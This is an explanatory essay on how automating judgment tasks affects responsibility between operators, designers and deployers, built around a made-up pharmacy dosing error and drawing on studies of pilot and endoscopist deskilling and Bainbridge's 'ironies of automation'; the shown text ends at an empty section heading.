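# Automation of cognitive tasks and the division of responsibility between operator and designer

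## Operators, designers and four kinds of responsibility

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did before, or could have done. These tasks were mostly physical for a long time, but software now also collects and interprets information, and recommends or makes decisions. Flight management systems control almost every part of an airliner's flight, algorithms do much of the trading in financial markets, and doctors use diagnostic programs to help interpret scans. A person usually stays in charge of such a system and answers for its results. Human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), moral philosophy and law all address how far that person can prevent the system's mistakes, and how much of the responsibility belongs to the people who built or installed it.

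In a made-up case, a hospital pharmacist works through a queue of prescriptions on a screen. For each one, a program reads the patient's record, calculates a dose and displays it above two buttons, approve and hold. The program recommends 660 milligrams of an antibiotic dosed at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the pharmacist approves it. The patient weighs 60 kilograms and should have had 300 milligrams. The hospital's record system stored the weight in pounds, as 132, and the program read that figure as kilograms. The overdose damages the patient's kidneys.

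The screen shows the dose but not the weight used to calculate it, and 660 milligrams would be right for a very heavy patient. The pharmacist could check the full record, which takes about two minutes, but the hospital expects her to clear one prescription a minute. A manager at the company that wrote the program had read a tester's warning that nothing in it checked the units, and had released the program anyway.

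The pharmacist is the operator, the person who uses or supervises a system while it works. The company is the designer, a term that covers all the people and organisations that specify, build, train and test a system before its use. The hospital is the deployer, because it put the program to use, connected it to the patient records and set the pharmacist's job, including the pace of the queue. Her work comes close to supervisory control, which *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes as a person setting high-level goals, monitoring the system and intervening only if necessary. Her work differs in that no dose leaves the pharmacy until she presses a button. At one prescription a minute, though, pressing approve may amount to little more than not intervening.

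### Four senses of the word

Asking who is responsible for the patient's injury raises several questions at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this about such questions in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him sane, and so responsible for his actions. The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and divided liability into legal and moral. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, counts legal and moral liability separately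 and leaves out capacity, which suits the pharmacist's case because nobody doubts her sanity.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job or position, and here it falls on the pharmacist, whose job is to check doses. Hart used "role" loosely enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. He did not think every duty was a responsibility, however. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but it would be odd to call the litter his responsibility. Hart was unsure how to draw the distinction, but his best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need care and attention over a long period. By that test, protecting patients from wrong doses is plainly a responsibility. The pharmacist formally has that responsibility, but she spends her day on something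 closer to pressing a button sixty times an hour, which looks more like the soldier's duty to pick up litter.

Causal responsibility is the contribution that someone's actions made to an outcome. In Hart's usage, things and events can have it too, as the storms did in the captain example. The shortest explanation of the overdose is that two computer systems used different units. The people who wrote the program and those who connected it to the records contributed to this mismatch, and the pharmacist's approval also contributed to the overdose. Listing these causes does not show how much each one contributed, so Douer and Meyer propose a numerical measure of the operator's share.

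Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can enforce, such as a duty to pay for harm. The hospital may well be liable, because many legal systems make an employer pay for its staff's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong.

Being morally responsible means being a fit target of blame or praise. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a fit target. The view that Tognazzini calls perhaps the most common descends from a 1962 essay by P. F. Strawson. It holds that a person is morally responsible if attitudes such as resentment or gratitude towards them would be appropriate. Most philosophers now insist on the word "appropriate", because people can hold someone responsible who is not. The patient's family may be furious with the pharmacist, whose name is on the approval. But on the facts given, their anger would be appropriate towards the manager who read the warning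 and released the program.

The four senses of responsibility can therefore lead to a pharmacist, a mismatch of units, a hospital and a manager at a software company. They are easy to confuse because they are connected. Tognazzini, who sums them up as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault", points out that someone who neglects a role can become responsible in the other three senses, and that someone who proves they had no part in causing a harm may be cleared of both blame and liability. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* separates six concepts and uses them to identify what the parties to a dispute about responsibility disagree on. For the pharmacist, the four senses are enough to expose the usual mistake of inferring from her role that the injury was her fault.

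### Control and knowledge

Besides a causal contribution, blame usually requires that the person had enough control over the action and knew enough about it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds these two conditions at the core of Hart's thinking and traces them back at least to Aristotle.

The knowledge condition is harder to state than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be at fault. To deserve blame, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, and what might follow. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative.

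The pharmacist did not know that she was approving an overdose, but she did know, as anyone in her job would, that programs sometimes get things wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such general knowledge is enough for blame. Some think that a person must foresee the particular kind of harm that occurs, others that it is enough to foresee harm of some kind. They also disagree about whether the person must have the thought in mind at the time. Those who think not can point to a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, yet still seems to blame. If they are right, a pharmacist who knows that the program can err but gives it no thought is not automatically excused. On the stricter view, she has an excuse for almost every approval she makes, which is hard to accept for a job that consists of checking.

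Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. John might have thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button, and most philosophers agree that this sort of ignorance does not fully excuse him. A minority argue that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew then that he was doing wrong, and that if people seldom know this, few of them are to blame for much. In the pharmacy, the corresponding act is not opening the patient's record. If the pharmacist had failed to open it because she was chatting to a colleague, her ignorance would be her own fault. But checking a record took two minutes and she had one minute per prescription, so she could not have checked them all, and nothing on the screen marked this one out.

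The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes several ways automation can weaken both conditions. People have less control because so many of them contribute to a computer system that no one person determines the outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands. They also have less control because designers fix in advance how the system will decide, sometimes years before anyone feels the effects. People have less knowledge because most of what a program does happens out of sight. Judges in several American states, for example, consulted risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the program calculated them, partly because its maker kept the method secret. The pharmacist, who sees the dose but not the weight, is in a similar position.

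People may also have the right information and disregard it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the advanced Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains lost confidence in that identification and did not dispute the cruiser's, because they assumed that Aegis had given its crew information that their own ships lacked.

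The control and knowledge that the operator loses do not all pass to the designer. Designers never meet the patient, and people use their products in ways they did not foresee. The company in the example could not have known that this hospital stored weights in pounds, but it could have known that some hospital would, and a check on the units is easy to add. The company can therefore be blamed if it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. When neither the operator nor the designer had enough control or knowledge, some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

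### Duty without power

Human-factors researchers call the pharmacist's predicament a responsibility-authority double bind. According to *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety* (Woods, 2005), people are in this bind when they face punishment for bad outcomes but no longer have enough authority over the processes that lead to those outcomes.

Woods's main illustration concerns written procedures, not software. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the managers of one plant ordered their staff to follow every procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so workers who followed them exactly could not always do the job properly. Workers who asked permission for each departure fell behind. Those who used their own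 judgement could be blamed if anything went wrong and, as licensed professionals, could be personally liable for fines. Woods, who takes the case from a study by the consultant Larry Hirschhorn, describes two ways people cope. Some follow the rules even where they do not fit, which passes responsibility to someone else. More often, people develop a covert way of working that gets the job done, while the paperwork shows them following the official one.

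Twenty years earlier, Woods had predicted the same trouble in *Cognitive Technologies* for people who work with expert programs. He imagined a program that prompts its user for data and produces a solution, which the user can only accept or override. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override. Woods argued that a user with only these two options risks rejecting every solution, perhaps on invented grounds, or overriding none, because the consequences of a bad override would be too serious. When a person refers a problem to a human specialist, authority and responsibility generally pass to the specialist together, whereas a user who gets a solution from the program remains responsible for the outcome. Woods was warning about an imaginary system and did not measure the effect, although he cited reports of the same bind among users of earlier decision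 aids and in industrial plants.

The pharmacist has a hold button and full formal authority to use it, but she cannot use it well. She cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one in the time she has, and each unnecessary hold delays a patient's treatment. Douer and Meyer distinguish operators who have no authority to act from those who have it but face a system too opaque to control. In a third case, the operator is free to override anything but hardly changes how often things go wrong, because of chance features of the machine or its surroundings. Douer and Meyer note that the law may still treat the operator as fully responsible in any of these situations.

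These points don't excuse every approval. If the screen had shown 6,600 milligrams, a competent pharmacist would have stopped the dose without knowing the patient's weight. A professional who goes along with an unsafe pace of work also arguably shares some of the blame for it, because she could have complained or refused, at least where refusing is realistic. But the hospital set that pace, in an earlier decision separate from the approval of any dose.

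The company can answer that its program only gives advice and that a qualified person approved the dose. Woods had seen this response often enough by 2005 to call it a kind of game, in which software makers credit the software when results are good, but say after an accident that it was optional or a backup and that the people using it were erratic. Sometimes the company will be right. To decide who should answer for a failure, one has to know what changes when a program takes over a person's thinking and not just the physical work, and where failures come from after that change.

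## How automating judgment differs from automating physical work

A hospital could automate several parts of a pharmacist's job. A robot arm could take boxes off the shelf, or a program could look up the patient's weight, calculate the dose or decide whether to hold the prescription. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to help designers choose among these options by considering first how a design would affect the people using it, and then factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

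Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had already described levels of automation in 1978, using a ten-step scale that runs from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At the fifth step, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves, which is roughly the pharmacist's arrangement. At the sixth, the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

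Four familiar kinds of machine divide the stages differently:

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drill | Person | Person | Person | Mostly machine |
| Autopilot holding a course | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the pilot's settings | Machine |
| Cockpit warning system | Machine | Machine | Person, sometimes with a suggested remedy | Person |
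| Diagnostic program for scans | Person takes the scan, machine reads it | Machine | Person, with the program's advice | Person |

The drill is an example of physical automation, in which a machine carries out an action that a person has chosen. The warning system and the diagnostic program are examples of cognitive automation, in which software gathers information, analyses it or chooses what to do. An autopilot combines physical and cognitive automation.

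### What changes for the operator

A wrong movement is usually visible, but a wrong inference can look exactly like a right one. If a drill slips, the person holding it can see that the hole is in the wrong place. If a dosing program misreads a patient's weight, the pharmacist's screen can still show a plausible dose, such as 660 milligrams, with no sign of the error. There are exceptions in both cases. A pump can deliver the wrong amount for hours without any outward sign, and a dose of 6,600 milligrams would stand out.

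Someone also has to settle a program's decision rule in advance, by writing it or by training the program on examples. The designer does this without seeing the particular case, whereas the person with the drill can look at the wall before deciding where the hole goes. For example, GI Genius marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, warn that the program's training examples may not cover the abnormal tissue of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up 13% of the patients in their trial. A doctor can allow for the disease during the examination, but if the program's rule is wrong for these patients, every copy has the same fault.

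A recommendation also depends on how bad its designers consider each kind of error, and the operator may disagree with them. Designers of a polyp detector, for example, have to trade missed polyps against false alarms. If they consider a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, marking a spot that has probability *p* of being a polyp is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 2%. If they consider a miss only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. A spot with a 5% chance of being a polyp would be marked at the first threshold but not the second, and the doctor sees only whether it is marked.

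Doctors complain about this trade-off. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. At hospitals that received the GI Genius detector, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.9% of examinations, up from 50.7%. The share fell slightly at the other hospitals. But half of the doctors who answered a survey said the device produced too many false positives. Its designers may have worried more about missed polyps than these doctors did, though doctors would make the same complaint if the detector were inaccurate.

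Finally, the operator may have no independent information to check the program against. During a colonoscopy, the doctor watches the same video that the program analyses and can look at the tissue it marks. The pharmacist sees a dose without the patient's weight used to calculate it, so she can check it only by opening the record and redoing part of the work. A doctor and a pharmacist who both accept a program's mistake may therefore have had very different amounts of information about it.

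### Which skills pilots lose

An operator can catch a program's wrong inferences only if they can still make the right ones themselves. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours each, had kept their flying skills. The study built on a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots today keep flying, but computers do much of the work.

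In a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, the pilots flew into an airport that most of them did not know. The copilot, who was part of the experiment, carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

To test hand-flying, the researchers removed the automation in stages. First, the autopilot followed a programmed route. Then the pilots moved the controls themselves, guided by a flight director, a display that tells them which control movements to make. Finally, they flew with neither, using the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

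On arrival, the pilots missed 15% of speeds and 10% of altitudes on basic instruments, compared with 8% and 2% with the autopilot, but differences between flying conditions in this phase were not statistically significant. On the approach, one of the 16 pilots lost the signal marking the runway's centreline and two lost the signal marking the descent path. They quickly noticed and broke off the landing. The pilots did worse in the busy minutes after giving up a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which condition was worse. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were rusty but largely intact.

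In the navigation test, the pilots used radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point on the route to the next. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to give up the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

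The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults:

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their altitude | 81% |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% left their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall | 94% |

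Correct altitude and heading readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not visibly look for them. Nearly all looked for a correct airspeed reading, but there was none to find. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

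About every two minutes during the flights, except when instruments were faulty, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they followed the flight director by hand and 6.9% on basic instruments. In the navigation test, the figure was 20% with the computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76), but mind-wandering did not predict hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots stop following the flight when the computer navigates, and so lose the habit of doing it themselves.

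That explanation is plausible, but a single test of 16 volunteers can't establish it. A pilot who tends to daydream might navigate badly in any aircraft. The pilots had also practised the two kinds of skill unequally. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, although only two also switched off the flight director, and none practised with beacons. Much of the gap between hand-flying and navigation may come from practice rather than from any difference between physical and mental skills.

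A larger experiment did find that hand-flying suffers without recent practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline picked them at random, so the results did not depend on confident volunteers. The task, described in *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), was a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Short-haul pilots, who had made about 16 landings in the previous month, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, who had made two to four. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

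In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed beyond the limits that apply in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers, even though the captains had more than four times as many flying hours. The captains were also about 20 years older, and they flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but some of the difference in results may still come from the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation also reported that 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation performed all five below the standard for an American airline licence, though they believed their skills were still good.

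These findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations from course, whereas the Munich experiments measured small ones, so the same pilot could do well in one study and poorly in the other. Together they suggest that pilots get worse at whatever they stop doing. They don't support a rule that only mental skills fade. A pilot can't prevent the decline just by being conscientious, because the airline decides how many landings each pilot makes and the designers of the flight computer decide how much navigating is left to the pilot.

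### Endoscopists without their program

In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using a program that marks polyps during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that doctors then did without the program to those from the three months before it arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

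Before the program arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without the program (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the effect persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the program's marks and searched less carefully without them. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when such a program was on.

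The clinics had changed in other ways too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may also have changed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

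Even with the program switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the trials compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already worsened from using it. But a change in workload or patients that lowered detection both with and without AI would produce the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

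Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, accept the drop but call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on a program to spot polyps may focus on other parts of the examination, and that this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the program is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

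Two studies since then have found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years, during which half of its examination rooms had a detection program. Unaided detection held steady overall and improved among doctors who were already good at it. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors working without the program found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The program's marks may therefore draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

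The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which shares a researcher with the Polish study, tested 13 doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the program, while they used it and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last nearly disappeared after adjustment for which doctor did each examination. The trial did not count smaller polyps, and some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the final period, so it could have missed a modest effect.

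The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline, if the program caused it, may be temporary. That would make it more like a change of habit than a lost ability, and it's fairer to expect doctors to correct a habit than to keep up an ability they no longer use at work. But they would first have to know about the decline, and a fall from 28% to 22% is hard to notice unless someone is keeping count.

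### Steering and other hard cases

Steering takes constant judgment as well as physical movement. Richard Jagacinski, in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), treats a control task as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A driver on a bend looks at the road, judges the car's path, chooses a correction and turns the wheel, many times a minute. The "hand-eye" skills in the 747 experiment were also partly cognitive, because they included reading the instruments.

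Whether automation is physical depends on which part of the job the machine takes over, not on whether the job involves the hands. Power steering supplies force and leaves every choice to the driver, so it is physical automation. A lane-keeping system finds the road markings with a camera, works out a correction and turns the wheel, so it automates all four stages. A flight director chooses the movement but leaves the pilot to make it by hand.

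The differences between physical and cognitive automation do not always occur together. Engineers write a lane-keeping system's rule long before the journey, but the driver can see the car drifting and check its position against the road. A syringe pump only carries out a nurse's instruction, but the nurse may be unable to see that it is running too fast. Judging how far an operator could have prevented a failure therefore requires looking at what the operator could see, check and change, not just at whether the machine was "cognitive".

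### Objections to levels of automation

Critics of the ten-step scale object that it treats control as a fixed quantity, so that any control the machine gains, the person loses. Some designs give both more control. If the pharmacist's program displayed the weight it had used and flagged any doubtful unit, it would do more of the work and she would have more control over the result. A scale like this also makes full automation look like the goal. Dividing the work into four stages gives a more precise description, but each stage still has its own scale. Sheridan himself expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the levels.

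Christopher Wickens, another of the model's creators, found with colleagues in 2010 that more automation could improve routine work without necessarily making people worse at handling failures. People often predict from the model that more automation improves routine performance and lightens the workload, but leaves people less aware of what is happening and worse at taking over when the machine fails. Writing in Hancock and colleagues, Wickens called this prediction elegant but perhaps too simple. He thought that clear displays might help people handle failures, along with training them to expect surprises and to understand the automation's logic. If he is right, a designer can't blame an operator's poor response on the level of automation alone, because a better display might have prevented it.

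The levels also describe who does each part of a task as if the task itself stayed the same. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that automation changes people's work and can give them new things to coordinate. The 747 pilots, for example, had to follow what the flight computer was doing, a job that did not exist when they navigated for themselves. The levels do not account for the time a person has for such work either. If the hospital gave the pharmacist ten minutes for each prescription instead of one, she could check every record, but her program would still be at the same level.

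## Why supervising a decision system gives less control than doing the task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that approving a program's decisions can be harder than making them, and sometimes impossible, even though the operator has less to do. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper became one of the most influential on automation. A 2017 tribute by Strauch, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems she described were still unresolved.

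### The tasks left over

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as inefficient and unreliable automate as much of the job as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping anyone do them. The operator's work is mostly checking that the machine works properly, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it doesn't.

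Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that a long spell of monitoring can turn an experienced operator back into a beginner. That operator may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy correction is making the plant respond oddly. The studies of pilots and endoscopists leave it unclear how fast skills fade, but any loss matters because operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

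The tasks left to the operator also tend to arise when the operator is already busy. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe "clumsy automation", which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. A flight computer saves pilots work in level flight, but they may have to reprogram it while they prepare to land. On cargo ships, automation reduced the work of crossing open sea, and owners cut crews from 30 or 40 people to as few as eight. The smaller crews must still handle the busy hours in port.

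To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that was impossible, time on a simulator. The Munich flying experiments support her, since recent landings predicted accuracy better than long experience did. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators the least experience of trouble. Most of this work falls on the deployer, which has to schedule the practice and pay for it. Training does not always keep up with the equipment. Lee and Seppelt report that three-quarters of the questions in the US Coast Guard's exam for radar operators tested skills that new equipment had automated, which left too little space for the judgment that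 operators still needed.

Even a fully skilled operator cannot take over instantly. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, including what was likely to happen next and what they might have to do about it. Operators keep this understanding up to date while they control the process, but if they have only been monitoring it and must act at once, they have very little information to act on.

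If a plant can shut down safely, it can do so automatically and give people time to think, but an aircraft in flight cannot do this. Where a failure leaves only seconds to act, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build the plant if designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

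Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Operators who are made to write down readings can still copy the numbers without taking them in. Artificial faults might keep operators alert, but would also teach them to distrust the machine.

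The half-hour limit may not apply to every monitoring job. Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself, for example, have more to look at than a steady dial. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on such drivers as mixed, although some studies found that they glanced away from the road much more.

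Another remedy, which Bainbridge credits to the engineer William Rouse, is to have a computer track the operator's eye movements and check that they are looking at the right instruments. This puts the work on the designer and could catch an operator who has stopped looking. It would help less with an operator who looks at a contradictory reading without registering it, which later experiments identified as one way people come to follow bad advice.

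Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. Bainbridge wanted designers to build automatic systems that fail obviously and that monitor whatever they control for unusual movements.

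### An impossible task?

Bainbridge's most serious objection was that a person asked to monitor a computer's decisions has been given an impossible task. A company installs the computer because it decides better than a person, working faster, taking more factors into account and applying its criteria more exactly. The company then asks a person to make sure that the decisions are right. That person cannot follow the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it when it disagrees with the computer.

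The argument is strongest when the person has no advantage over the machine. A machine that is better on average can still go wrong in a case where a person has information the machine lacks. The pharmacist's program is better at arithmetic than she is, but she might well spot the mistake if she could see the patient, or even the figure of 132 kilograms. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, as with the 6,600-milligram dose. Her task is nearly impossible because she sees only the result on the screen and the hospital allows her only a minute to check it.

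Designers can reduce this problem by giving the operator independent information to judge the output by. Bainbridge also proposed that, where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically better. Both remedies take time. She cited a study in which a computer aid made results worse because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. If the pharmacist properly checked every dose, the program might save her no time.

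Operators may also resist a job that consists of monitoring. Bainbridge described such work as very boring yet very responsible, with no opportunity to gain or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, night-shift operators turned off the automatic control unless managers were present.

### Out of the loop

Researchers call this loss of awareness and readiness the out-of-the-loop problem. The loop is roughly the cycle in which a person acts, sees the effect and adjusts, but Merat (2019) reports that a team of specialists who met to define it for driving disagreed fundamentally about what the loop was.

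In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that makes recommendations in a specialised field, for a navigation task and then had it fail. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the design had left people. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. Strauch cites an earlier experiment in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

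Automation can also remove feedback. Lee and Seppelt describe paper mills whose operators moved from the factory floor to control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system lost the satellite signal and switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The crew did not notice the switch for more than a day. The electronic chart showed the ship on its planned course while it drifted miles away. The crew bear some of the blame, because they also failed to act on signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. But the designers had combined the ship's navigation data into a single position on the chart without showing how good the data were.

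In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley states a general rule she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or did more within a stage. Because the experiments used very different tasks and measures, the researchers compared only rank orders. A correlation of 1 means that a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

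| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed, although the results for awareness varied and the workload result was not quite statistically significant. The research team included Christopher Wickens, who had found in 2010 that more automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures.

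Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep the understanding they need to carry on alone. They recommend leaving operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a difficult takeover would be a serious concern.

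That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Six experiments compared systems that choose actions for people with systems that don't, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. In one of the 18, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people were even more aware of the situation when the machine made the decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The correlation is a good reason to test a design especially carefully if it chooses actions for people, but it doesn't settle how much any particular workplace should automate.

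In the pharmacy, a less automated design would show the patient's weight and the standard dose per kilogram, and let the pharmacist decide the dose. She would probably work more slowly. Most of the burden would fall on the company, which would have to redesign the screen, and the hospital, which would have to accept a longer queue.

### Following the machine's advice

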